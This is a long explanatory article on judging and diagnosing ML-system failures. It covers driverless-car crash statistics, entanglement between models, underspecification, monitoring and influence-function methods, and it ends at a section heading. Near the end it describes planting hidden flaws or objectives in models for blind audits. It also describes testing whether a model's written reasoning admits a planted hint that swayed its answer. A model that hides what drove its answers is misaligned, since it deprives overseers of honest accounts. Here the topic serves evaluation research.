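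A failure can reverse the advantage. After one death, the method requires 3.88 billion miles to support a claim of fewer than 4.12 deaths per billion miles, even with 90 per cent initial confidence. A standard Bayesian calculation that treats all rates as equally likely beforehand requires 1.15 billion. A nearly perfect car would hardly ever have had the accident, so the accident is strong evidence against the hypothesis that the car is nearly perfect. The strength of that evidence depends on the lowest death rate the assessor considers possible, which Zhao and colleagues set at one in 10¹⁵ miles. With a lowest rate of one in 10¹², their formula would require about 2.2 billion miles, yet no road test could distinguish between those two rates.

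The least favourable assumptions for judging whether the rate is below the limit differ from those for estimating what rate to expect. Zhao and colleagues show that using either set for the other question gives an answer that is too optimistic.

### When the developers retrain the model

Since retraining can change every parameter, the old model's 30,000 successes are evidence about the new one only if something connects the two.

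One way to connect the old trial to the new model is to run the new model on the trial's stored records. This is a fresh test on 30,000 cases if the developers have not used those records for retraining or for choosing between versions. Otherwise, a good result may show only that they fitted the model to the records. Replay also works less well for a car than for an alarm, because the new model may steer differently and take the car into situations that the old recording does not contain.

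A second argument relies on protective equipment that stays the same when the model changes. For example, if a separate, conventionally programmed channel prevents most accidents, a new model barely changes the overall accident rate. Zhao and colleagues accept this only as a first approximation, because a new model may make different mistakes, including some that the safety channel cannot handle.

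They also calculate how much of an old version's driving record counts towards a new version if the assessor is confident, but not certain, that the new version is no worse. Suppose the assessor required version A to drive 69 million miles without a death, and it has done so. If the assessor is certain that version B is at least as safe, B needs no further miles to support the same claim. At 99 per cent confidence B needs about 19 million, and at 80 per cent about 170 million. The last figure is more than twice what A needed, because A had direct evidence that its designers had met their target, whereas the only evidence for B in this calculation is its resemblance to A. Developers who have evidence about B's own design should therefore present it.

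Salako and Muhammad describe later work by Bishop and colleagues that makes deployment gradual. The operator starts with little exposure, calculates a conservative estimate of the chance that the system will run without failure over a limited period ahead, and increases exposure as the record of safe operation grows. This limits the harm that a bad version can do while there is little evidence about it.

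### The record of driverless cars

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has published the most extensive record. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares its cars with human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most.

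It reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82 per cent. The human figure includes a correction for the injury crashes, about a third, that people do not report to the police. Without the correction the reduction would still be about 74 per cent. Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were also 82 per cent less frequent. For selected types of injury crash, Waymo's figures are:

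| Type of injury crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

The peer-reviewed study behind the method (Kusano and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*, the study found similar reductions, including 96 per cent in intersection crashes and 92 per cent in crashes with pedestrians.

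An independent check gives a smaller overall figure. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), used the crash reports that companies must file with the federal regulator. Those reports include scrapes that an ordinary driver would not report, so the researchers counted only crashes for which they judged that a reasonable person would have called the police. They found 64 in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68 per cent. Chance variation in the count of 64 would alone allow a reduction of anywhere from about 60 to 76 per cent, and this range does not include the uncertainty from the researchers' judgements about individual reports.

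IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports crash rates lower than those of human drivers by 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and only 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher. Waymo itself reports a 90 per cent reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. The two studies count different crashes, and IIHS compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, whereas Waymo weights its comparison towards the streets its cars use. Either difference could explain part of the gap.

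The choice of comparison group is also disputed. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) cites critics who object that average human traffic includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Insurance data partly address this objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) recounts that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of the latest generation of vehicles. There is no comparable figure for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

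Driverless cars also often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a preprint that covers all operators, Jang (2026) found nobody aboard in 52 per cent of driverless crashes. In his comparison, about 28 per cent of driverless crashes injured someone, against 66 per cent of crashes involving human-driven cars, and he attributes about 42 per cent of this gap to empty cars. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that its airbag crashes fell by as much as its injury crashes. This is a good reason to think empty cars explain only a small part of Waymo's result.

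Jang's comparison does not require mileage data, which most companies do not publish, but it shows only the share of crashes of each type, not how often crashes happen. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. In the more severe rear-end crashes, the driverless car was far more often the one struck. Teoh and colleagues likewise found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40 per cent less often. This probably explains why front-to-rear crashes show the smallest improvement in the table.

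The data are barely sufficient to measure the effect on serious injuries. Waymo reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, about three instead of 58. Because three is a small number, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85 to 99 per cent, though even 85 per cent is large. In Atlanta the company reports a reduction of 100 per cent, but human drivers would have had only about 1.9 such crashes over the same mileage. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had none about 15 per cent of the time.

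Deaths remain too rare to compare. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in the federal reports for July 2021 to December 2024, and Waymo does not publish a separate fatality rate because it considers its mileage insufficient. Its 271 million miles are close to RAND's requirement of 275 million, but that figure assumes no deaths and a national rate that includes freeways. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. The record includes little freeway driving, although 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen on freeways, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It also includes little driving in snow, which the five areas seldom get.

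Waymo also pools the miles of successive software releases, because separating them would leave too few crashes in each group to analyse. But a passenger rides with the current release. Waymo says in a separate post that it now drives more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, a single release would have to stay unchanged for about 69 weeks, without one death, to reach RAND's 275 million miles.

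## Why failure causes are hard to trace

A long test can show how often a system fails, but after a failure someone has to decide what to change. This was simple for the drug-dose program, because engineers could find the missing conversion, add it and retest the program with 154 pounds. In an ML-driven system, there may be no faulty line of code, a correction in one place may alter behaviour elsewhere, and the failure may be discovered months after its cause.

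### From a requirement to the parameters

Engineers who write conventional safety software link each requirement to the code that meets it and the tests that check it. If a program that calculates doses has to convert pounds to kilograms, a reviewer can follow the link to the line that does the conversion and read it. If the conversion test fails, the reviewer can use the same link to get back to that line.

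Suppose the hospital requires its alarm to detect deterioration as reliably in patients over 80 as in younger ones. The developers can link this requirement to the records of older patients in the training data and to a test on such patients, but not to the parameters that meet it, because any parameter may affect the scores of young and old alike. If the test fails, the developers can follow the links to a set of records and a test result, but not to a part of the model that an engineer could read and correct.

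Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) provide templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems. They base confidence in an ML-based sensor on real and simulated trials and on how developers built it, including the adequacy of the data and the training process. They also ask for a separate justification that the written requirements are well defined, complete and valid. Such an argument may give good grounds for relying on the sensor, but it is less helpful for investigating a single failure, because the data, the training and the trials all concern the model as a whole.

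Some methods estimate which training examples or which parts of a system produced an output, but only experiments can show how accurate those estimates are.

### Changing one part changes the others

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley and colleagues (2015) at Google describe a further obstacle, which they call entanglement and sum up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". ML systems mix their input signals together, so engineers cannot improve one in isolation. If the distribution of one input's values changes, the importance or use of all the others may change too. Adding or removing an input can have the same effect, as can changing the learning settings or the selection of data.

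For example, the alarm's model might use both breathing rate and blood oxygen, which often reveal the same lung trouble. The hospital buys cheaper oxygen sensors with noisier readings, and the developers retrain the model. The retrained model gives less weight to oxygen and more to breathing rate. A year later, a faulty breathing reading that the old model would have tolerated causes a missed alarm. An investigator who checks how the system measures and processes breathing rate will find that nobody has changed it for years.

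Entanglement also occurs between models. Developers often combine several models because each makes different mistakes. Sculley and colleagues warn that improving one model can make the combination less accurate if the improved model's remaining errors overlap more with those of the others.

Suppose the hospital uses two models and sounds the alarm if either gives a warning. A patient goes unnoticed only if both models miss him. The developers then retrain the first model on records that the second model had also learned from. For 1,000 patients who get worse, the results are:

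| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by the first model | 100 | 40 |
| Missed by the second model | 50 | 50 |
| Missed by both, so no alarm | 5 | 30 |

The first model now detects 96 per cent of these patients, up from 90, but the system as a whole detects 97 per cent, down from 99.5. The first model used to miss patients more or less independently of the second, but now the second model also misses most of the patients that the first one misses.

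It is hard to say which model is at fault for the additional 25 missed patients. Both are at fault by the counterfactual test, since a warning from either would have set off the alarm. Comparing the system before and after the change implicates the first model, the only part that changed. But an engineer who tested that model alone would have approved the new version, because it misses fewer patients than the old one. The second model misses more patients than the first, but it works exactly as it did when the system was performing well.

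The most useful explanation is probably that the design depended on the two models missing different patients, and nobody checked whether they still did after the retraining. An engineer could not discover this by examining either model alone.

Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, looked for a practical way to choose which component of a real-world image-captioning system to repair. In a system made up of distinct components, errors can grow or disappear as they pass from one component to the next, so a bad caption does not reveal which component caused it. The researchers had human workers complete tasks that simulated the repair of a component, then measured how much the whole system could be expected to improve.

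Designers can learn something from this that they cannot learn by testing components one at a time. In the alarm example, however, a simulated repair of either model would rescue the same 30 patients, so the method would rank the two equally. A simulated repair may also be better than any the developers can achieve; when they actually improved the first model, the system got worse.

### Models with equal test scores

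Two models can do equally well on every available test and still behave differently in use. A model with two inputs is enough to show how this happens. Let *x*₁ measure how far a patient's breathing rate is above normal, and *x*₂ how much more often than usual the nurses recorded observations. Nurses check sicker patients more often, so suppose that in this hospital's records the two inputs, suitably scaled, are always equal. The model computes

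*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

and converts the result into a score. Because *x*₁ = *x*₂, the result is (*w*₁ + *w*₂)*x*₁, and the loss depends only on the sum of the two weights. Suppose the loss is smallest when they add up to 1. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 then give exactly the same scores as weights of 0 and 1, both on the training records and on any test records from the same hospital.

Training starts from random weights. A slight increase in *w*₁ has the same effect on the loss as an equal increase in *w*₂, so each training step moves both weights by the same amount and their difference never changes. If the weights start at 0.3 and −0.1, they end at 0.7 and 0.3. If they start at −0.4 and 0.6, they end at 0 and 1.

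At a second hospital, bedside machines record observations at fixed intervals, so *x*₂ is always 0. The first model still responds to a raised breathing rate, but only 70 per cent as strongly as before, and the second model does not respond at all.

The two models have the same code, training records and test scores. Their training differed only in the random numbers it started from. Those numbers count as a cause of the failure under the counterfactual test, since a different draw would have produced a model that responds to breathing. But knowing this does not help anyone prevent the next failure. It would be more useful to know that nobody could tell from the records whether a model was responding to breathing or to the nurses' behaviour. The developers could then look for records in which the two inputs differ, or remove the second input.

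This condition is called underspecification, because the data and tests leave open which of several behaviours the model will have. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) treats it as a general problem for the field. Inputs in real records seldom match perfectly, but large models have far more parameters than this one and can therefore fit the same records in many more ways.

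### Silent and delayed failures

Ordinary software often crashes or reports an error when it breaks. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, describe ML systems as failing silently, by making wrong decisions while everything appears to run normally. They held seven focus groups with 37 people from six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. One participant's team noticed only "after a few months" that one of the filters they had applied to some combined tables was discarding a quarter of the data.

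A failure is harder to trace when it is noticed long after its cause, because other things change in the meantime. A team that notices a problem within an hour of an update will naturally suspect that update. After several months, it may have to consider dozens of updates, along with changes in its customers.

Teams often do not find out quickly whether a model's outputs were right, so they watch for indirect signs of trouble. A team in one focus group knew that its model should give a positive answer in about 5 per cent of cases. A jump to 20 per cent would mean that something was wrong with either the population or the model, but the team would not know which. A participant in another group had noticed that a model was processing far fewer cases than usual, and discovered that an earlier part of the system had stopped sending one of the inputs.

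Indirect signs can also mislead. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) points out that a change in a model's inputs does not always make its outputs worse, and that a model can go wrong while its inputs look unchanged. In the focus groups, teams with extensive monitoring complained of false positives. One team reduced them by treating a change as important only when several signals changed together.

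Some failures destroy the evidence of their own causes. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) includes an interview with a product owner who analyses crash data from vehicle fleets. In the most severe crashes, the impact destroys the equipment that collects the data. He said his team could study 10,000 crashes and still lack the most important 10 per cent, which includes 95 per cent of the fatal accidents. Collecting more data in the same way would not fill this gap.

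### Failures that alter the training data

A system's decisions can change the records that its successor learns from. Suppose 100 patients show a certain pattern of readings, and 70 of them would need intensive care if nobody intervened. The alarm's model has learned this and gives each of them a score of 0.70, above the threshold of 0.60. The alarms sound, doctors treat the patients early, and only 20 go to intensive care.

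In the next year's training records, therefore, 20 of every 100 patients with this pattern were transferred. The developers retrain the model on these records, and it now gives such patients a score of 0.20. No alarms sound, and 70 of the next 100 such patients go to intensive care.

An investigator would find accurate records, a training program that worked correctly and a score that matched the data. The retrained model failed because its predecessor's alarms had saved patients, and the label does not distinguish those patients from ones who were never in danger. If the developers retrain again on the records of the bad year, the score will return to 0.70 and the problem will disappear, perhaps before anyone has understood it, but it will later recur.

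Developers can avoid this by making predictions for some cases without acting on them, which shows what happens without the model's influence. Teams in two of the focus groups do this for a small share of cases. Other teams had considered it but found that regulation or the risk of losses ruled it out. In a hospital, it would mean withholding alarms for patients the system predicts are in danger.

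### Systems that change while the evidence comes in

In *OOM-RL II*, Liu and Chen (2026) tried to explain a bad spell in their own share-trading system. Language-model agents wrote most of the changes to its software on human instructions, and a human operator supervised the release of those changes. The account did badly in the spring, then recovered strongly. Over the 241 trading days to the end of September 2026, it gained money and outperformed a broad market index, but its average return after adjusting for market exposure was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

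Liu and Chen could not confirm an obvious explanation, that the model did badly in an unfavourable market and recovered when the market changed, because the records did not show that the same model had been in use throughout. People had changed the code and settings during the period of poor results, and the system had not stored which version produced each recommendation. The operator also made some choices by hand, such as replacing shares that could not be bought that day, so even a complete record of the recommendations would not explain every trade.

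In March, for example, the developers changed how the software looked up its prediction models. A recommendation from around that time with no link to a particular run of the program may be consistent with both the old method and the new one. A stored link would show which method produced it. Liu and Chen stress that the link still wouldn't show whether the other method would have avoided a loss, because that depends on the later trades and on how the market would have moved. Finding a cause therefore requires more than records that identify the version, though those records are necessary.

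The developers propose that such systems store the exact code, settings, models and data behind each recommendation, and separately record what people did with it. Nobody has yet tested whether this makes diagnosis easier. The study covers one system, and its developers had an interest in the findings, although they reported that they could not identify a cause, which does not make them look good.

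### What practitioners report

In seven sessions of about an hour each, Leest and colleagues asked participants to go through particular incidents and explain how each problem surfaced and how they found its cause. Data problems were the most common kind of failure, appearing in six of the seven sessions. In five sessions, participants said complicated dependencies were hard to follow, and in five the teams had no systematic overview of their system and relied on memory and on working backwards by hand.

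One of these teams spent "a pretty busy two weeks" tracing a rise in false positives to a changed setting in how source data entered the system. A team at another company had software that automatically drew a graph of its data processing. When the number of samples fell, the graph showed where the drop occurred, and the team soon found the filter responsible. The faults differed, so the comparison proves little, but it suggests that part of the difficulty comes from poor records and would be easy to remove.

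The records needed to trace a failure often exist, but nobody connects them. One participant said that his team tracks every version of its settings but doesn't automatically check whether a sudden change in the model's outputs coincides with a change of version. The fault may also lie outside the models, for example in hand-written decision rules. A participant from a bank estimated that the bank had about a hundred times as many of these rules as models.

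Gopinath and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners from nine organisations between April and June 2026. Nine of the 16 worked on vehicles and other safety-critical systems. One of these nine compared older driving software, which has separate stages for perceiving, planning and steering, with newer "end-to-end" models that go directly from camera images to control of the car. Engineers can examine what passes between the stages of the older software, but end-to-end models offer no such intermediate results. He said that these models can learn false associations, for instance between a red light and moving forward. Engineers diagnose the models by testing one version against another.

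Another interviewee called this the "pixel to torque" problem. When a car does the wrong thing, it is hard to tell whether the fault lay in the images, the training data or the inside of the model. Gopinath and colleagues nevertheless conclude that failures are "not untraceable", but that finding the cause has become laborious and indirect. They attribute part of this difficulty to how the work is organised. Each team looks after its own data source, model or check, and nobody is responsible for how these connect, so a defect can pass through several stages that all look correct.

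Some of the checks also miss certain mistakes. One engineer's team cannot inspect all its labelled road scenes, so it runs a trained model over them and re-examines those where the model's output differs strongly from the label. This finds many labelling mistakes. But if the labellers consistently made the same mistake, the model will have learned it, and its output will match the wrong labels.

In AI agents, stored memory is another place where faults can be hard to find. An interviewee described a coding agent that behaved strangely because its memory had become corrupted. It recovered when someone cleared the memory and reloaded the code. The defect was not in any training set, and clearing a memory may also erase the evidence of what went wrong. Only three of the 16 participants discussed agent memory in depth.

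Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 sources on monitoring ML systems in use, including 37 academic sources and 57 others such as preprints and tool websites. They selected these from 7,186 search results, keeping only sources connected with real deployments or practitioners. Of the 19 kinds of difficulty they identified, the most often reported was finding the root cause of a problem across interacting components, which appeared in 31 sources. Gaps in skills and organisation came second, with 30 sources, and deciding between competing aims in monitoring came third, with 19.

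These counts show how often sources mention a difficulty, not how often it occurs or how much harm it does, and companies that sell diagnostic tools have a reason to mention it. Still, Naveed and colleagues found that software now detects problems and sends alerts largely by itself, while people do most of the investigating. They divided an ML system into five layers, from data preparation to the application that uses the model's output. None of the 94 sources described monitoring all five, and only eight covered four. Of the 78 sources that presented a monitoring method or tool, 45 offered no formal evaluation, and nine reported a test in live use.

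All three studies report that tracing is difficult, partly because responsibility is divided. None measured how often practitioners identify the wrong cause. Participants could describe only the incidents they knew about, and a team that blamed the wrong component may never learn of its mistake.

### Boundaries between organisations

Tracing becomes harder still when the next record belongs to someone else. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined how far outsiders could follow the decisions of X, the social network, which published much of the code that chooses posts for its users in 2023 and updated it in 2025. The release contains about 615,000 lines. Bekavac and Mayer started from the finished timeline and followed each decision back to the code and data that produced it. They also checked whether the current system still used each piece of code they came to. They put the components into four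 classes:

- the release contains both the logic and its settings;
- the logic is visible, but the settings in use are not;
- the code calls an outside service or model whose workings are hidden;
- only a name appears.

They then traced how the code treats a reply from a user with a paid verification badge when it is shown to someone who does not follow that user. If the reply's author complained that hardly anyone had seen it, an auditor could establish some of the reasons. The code drops posts more than 48 hours old. It also multiplies the post's score by 0.75 because it is a reply, and by 0.75 again because the viewer does not follow the author, which leaves 56 per cent of the original score. X may use other values in practice.

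The original score comes from Navi, a model that predicts the probability of 15 kinds of response, such as a like or a repost. The release does not include Navi. The weights that combine its predictions are all zero in the public code, and X sets the real ones elsewhere. Certain filters, when switched on, remove posts that X's language model, Grok, has labelled as spam, violent or adult. The release does not include Grok's instructions or explain what counts as spam. The auditor can therefore list possible causes of a failure but cannot determine which one was responsible.

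Bekavac and Mayer found 13 such dead ends in the code that the current system uses. The release also contains old code that the current product never reaches. Thirty-six references to missing settings in that code would have looked like further dead ends if Bekavac and Mayer had not checked whether it was still in use. The 2023 versions multiplied the scores of paying verified users by two or four, depending on whether the viewer followed them, but the 2025 system no longer does so. Verification is now an input to the hidden model and might raise or lower a post's score. An auditor who did not check which code was in use could have blamed a mechanism that X had stopped using.

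X's own engineers presumably have access to most of what is missing, so the audit shows a limit on what outsiders can trace. A company that buys a model or data from a supplier is in much the same position as the auditors. Participants in the focus groups repeatedly described trouble that began in parts of the system run by another team or an outside firm, such as corrupted data from a third party. Teams in only two of the seven sessions systematically checked the quality of source data as it arrived. When a failure occurs, the buyer needs the supplier's records to explain it. A contract can give the buyer a right to those records, but that helps only if the supplier has kept them.

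### Causal maps of ML systems

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps*, propose that organisations make the search for causes more systematic by mapping what influences what in their ML systems and in the world around them. In their example, a company predicts which customers are likely to leave, decides which of them to contact, and uses a second model to rank the offers it might send, and one week it sees different rankings.

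The first map shows only the final output of each part of the system, from data on customers' activity to the ranked offers. If the choice of customers to contact has changed but everything before it has not, the team responsible for that choice investigates using a second map, which shows the steps and settings inside its part. If the data had already changed when it entered the system, investigators turn to a map of the environment, which includes influences such as the mix of customers or a service outage. They may find an outside cause there, or have to accept that they cannot tell what caused the change.

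At each stage an algorithm estimates how much each influence contributed. Suppose that last week half of a company's customers were young and visited its website ten times each, while the older half visited four times each. The average was seven visits. This week only a fifth of customers are young, and they visit eight times each, while the older customers still visit four times. The average has fallen by 2.2, to 4.8.

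If only the mix of ages had changed, the average would have fallen by 1.8. If only the young customers' habits had changed, it would have fallen by 1.0. These add up to more than the actual fall of 2.2, because a change in young people's habits lowers the average less when there are fewer young people. The Shapley value, one method that Leest and colleagues suggest, averages the effect of each change over the possible orders of the changes. The change in ages accounts for 1.8 if it came first and 1.2 if it came second, so its share is 1.5. The change in habits accounts for 1.0 if it came first and 0.4 if it came second, so its share is 0.7, and the two shares add up to the whole fall.

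The maps require far more detailed records than most organisations keep. They must connect each observation, through the model's inputs and predictions, to the decision that followed. Current tools usually follow tables or columns of data, and often only as far as the model. Leest and colleagues call this detailed tracking an open problem. It also takes a lot of work, because the parts of a system run at different times and someone has to align their records. Where such tracking is impossible, they suggest following summary figures for each part instead. Teams would also have to keep the maps up to date together, across the same boundaries that now make tracing difficult.

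Even with perfect records, the maps would explain only changes. In the hospital with two models, they would show the retraining of the first model as the only cause of the additional missed patients. That correctly describes what changed, but it leaves out the second model, which missed the same patients. If a model has scored very old patients too low since its first day, there is no shift to prompt a search for the cause.

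Leest and colleagues have not yet tested the maps. They call for experiments on simulated systems, some with incomplete maps and records, followed by case studies in companies and a comparison of the algorithms' accuracy and cost.

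## Experiments on tracing failures

After a real incident, investigators often cannot confirm that they have found the right cause. Experiments avoid this problem by establishing the cause first. Researchers either plant a fault or ask people to study a failure and label its cause. They then test a diagnostic method on many such cases, without giving it the answers, and count how often it finds the right cause.

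When researchers plant a fault, they know for certain what caused the failure, but the fault may be simpler than those that arise by accident. Labelled failures are real, but the labels are judgements and may be mistaken, so a method can be marked wrong for a correct answer. A score on either kind of test means little unless it is compared with random guessing, which finds the one faulty step in a five-step log 20 per cent of the time.

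### Tracing a prediction to its training data

Suppose the hospital's alarm gives a patient the wrong score, and investigators suspect some of the records it was trained on. They could remove one record, train the model again and see whether the score changes. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) treats this kind of retraining as the natural "ground truth" for any method that traces outputs to data. With 100,000 records, testing each one this way would take 100,000 training runs to explain one score.

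Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, proposed estimating the answer without retraining. Let *z* be a training example, *z*ₜ the case to be explained, *θ* the trained parameters and *L* the loss. The influence of *z* on the loss for *z*ₜ is

*I*(*z*, *z*ₜ) = −∇*L*(*z*ₜ, *θ*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*).

The terms are easiest to read from right to left:

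- ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*) is the gradient for the training example. It lists how fast the loss on that example changes as each parameter increases, and so how hard the example pulls on each parameter. An example that the model already fits well hardly pulls at all.
- *H*, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the parameters move. Its inverse converts the pull into a movement. If the other examples hold a parameter firmly in place, the same pull moves it less.
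- ∇*L*(*z*ₜ, *θ*) converts that movement into a change in the loss on the case to be explained.
- The minus sign is there because extra weight on *z* moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss on *z*.

The result, *I*, is the rate at which the loss on *z*ₜ changes as *z* gains weight. Each of the *n* training examples has a weight of 1/*n*, so removing *z* changes the loss by about −*I*/*n*.

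Suppose a model has one parameter, *θ*, which it predicts as the length of stay for every patient, and its loss is ½(*θ* − stay)². The 100 training patients stayed 4 days on average, so training sets *θ* to 4. One of them stayed 24 days. For a new patient who stays 3 days, the loss is 0.5. The gradient is 4 − 24 = −20 for the long-stay patient and 4 − 3 = 1 for the new one, and *H* is 1. The influence is therefore 20, and removing the long-stay patient should change the new patient's loss by −20/100 = −0.20. After retraining without the long-stay patient, *θ* is 3.80 and the loss is 0.32, so the actual change is −0.18.

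The estimate is slightly off because the formula describes a tiny change in weight, and removing a patient is a larger change. The derivation also assumes that training has found the lowest possible average loss and that the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. A neural network's loss is generally not convex, and developers often stop training before it reaches its lowest point.

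Koh and Liang checked their estimates against retraining. They trained a simple classifier on 55,000 images of handwritten digits and chose a test image that it misclassified. They then removed each of the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence separately, retraining the classifier each time. The predicted and actual changes matched closely. The method also found influences that a search for similar-looking images would miss. For example, one training image of a 7 made the classifier less likely to recognise another 7, because the model treated the two as very different.

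### Why the estimates failed in larger networks

Later tests were less encouraging. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found the estimates fairly accurate in small networks, often wrong in deep and wide ones, and highly imprecise on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Their quality also depended on training settings and on which test case the researchers chose. The dependence on test case is a problem for accident investigators, who have to explain the failure that occurred even if the estimates for it are poor.

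*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) had already described another kind of instability. In the formula, only the gradient for *z*ₜ depends on the case being explained. A small change to that case can greatly alter this gradient, and the effect grows with the number of inputs. Investigators could therefore trace two nearly identical failures to different training examples.

It was still unclear why influence estimates performed poorly in deep networks when *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) examined the procedures that researchers use to validate them. Checking an estimate by retraining is difficult partly because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are random, so two runs on the same data produce different models. If this randomness typically moves a patient's score by 0.05, and removing one record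 moves it by 0.001, a single retraining can neither confirm nor refute the estimate.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, make this precise. Let *f* be the loss after retraining and *g* the prediction of it. Averaged over the randomness of training, the squared error of the prediction is

(*g* − E[*f*])² + Var(*f*).

A better method of tracing outputs to data can reduce the first term but not the second. Ilyas and Engstrom remove the second term by fixing the starting parameters and the order of the data. They then ask how this particular model would have turned out with different training data. Their method, MAGIC, calculates the influence of the training data exactly by working backwards through every step of training, whereas earlier methods for large networks approximated it.

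MAGIC was tested by removing random subsets, each 1 per cent of the training data, and retraining the model without them. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes the measure of success in full. The tester adds up the method's scores for the examples in each subset to predict the retrained model's output, ranks the subsets by predicted and by actual output, and calculates the correlation between the two rankings. A value of 1 means the rankings match, and 0 means they are unrelated. On a small image classifier, MAGIC scored 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. On a language model with about two billion parameters, it scored 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing.

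These very good results suggest that the earlier trouble came largely from the approximations. But an investigator would rarely remove a random 1 per cent. She would want to know, for example, what happens if she removes all the records from one ward, which is a more lopsided change. Adding up individual scores is also less reliable for a group of similar records, because the sum can count near-duplicates more than once.

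MAGIC also requires "smooth" training, in which a small change in how the training data is weighted has a steady, predictable effect. Many standard training routines are not smooth. Developers can often construct a smooth version, but they must do so before training the model, and they must be able to repeat the training run exactly.

Because MAGIC holds the random starting weights constant, a single analysis cannot show how they affect a model. In the earlier example of two models with equal test scores, one relied on how often nurses recorded observations only because of its starting weights. MAGIC would trace each model's scores to the training records. Investigators would have to repeat the analysis from several starting points to discover that the same records could produce either model. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest averaging over such repetitions to learn how the training procedure typically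 behaves.

The amount of computation is another obstacle, because MAGIC needs a separate pass back through the whole training run for each prediction. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) proposes ways to estimate the scores for many predictions from a limited number of passes. *GUILD* (2026) uses MAGIC to choose what data to collect for systems that learn by imitation. Its calculation uses one overall measure of performance, so the number of separate predictions matters less. An investigation of a single serious failure may also need only one pass.

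### Planting a flaw inside a model

Other diagnostic tools examine the trained model, for instance by marking the readings that raised a score the most. An experimenter can test such a tool by planting a flaw. She adds a meaningless letter K to the bed number of nearly every training patient who got worse, and trains an alarm on the altered records. To confirm that the alarm relies on the K, she removes the letter from some test records and checks that their scores drop. She also trains a second alarm on unaltered records. Then she shows the tool's explanations for both alarms to people who don't know which is which, and asks which alarm they would refuse to use.

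The experiment needs the sound alarm because a tool that casts suspicion on every model would expose every planted flaw. Rejecting 18 of 20 flawed alarms is impressive if the testers also reject only 2 of 20 sound ones, but worthless if they reject 18 of the sound ones too. What the testers know also matters, since someone told to look for a stray letter has a much easier task than an investigator who doesn't know what kind of flaw to expect.

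A blind audit puts auditors closer to the investigator's position. One team trains a model with a hidden flaw or objective, and other teams try to find it without being told what it is. The outcome depends on what the auditors can see. A team with access to the training records might find the letter K by simple counting, which would not be evidence that tools for inspecting a model's internals work. A planted flaw also tends to have one origin and a short description, whereas the alarm's low scores for very old patients came from many separate decisions by doctors about whom to move to intensive care.

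### Checking a model's stated reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. One way to test whether this text reveals the cause of a mistake is to plant a hint. The experimenter asks a multiple-choice question twice, once unchanged and once with a remark that favours a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the remark probably caused the switch, and an accurate account of the reasoning would mention the hint.

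A model's answers vary from run to run, so some switches happen without a hint. Suppose that over 1,000 questions the model switches to the favoured option 220 times with the hint and 20 times without it. The hint then accounts for about 200 switches. If the model's reasoning mentions the hint in 80 of them, the rate of admission is 40 per cent.

At such a rate, an investigator could learn something when the reasoning mentions an influence, but could not rule one out just because the reasoning omits it. A high rate would be reassuring mainly about influences like the hint, which appears in the question and is easy to put into words. If the model picked up a tendency from thousands of training examples, the question contains no sentence that the model's reasoning could cite as the source.

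### Finding the decisive step in an agent's log

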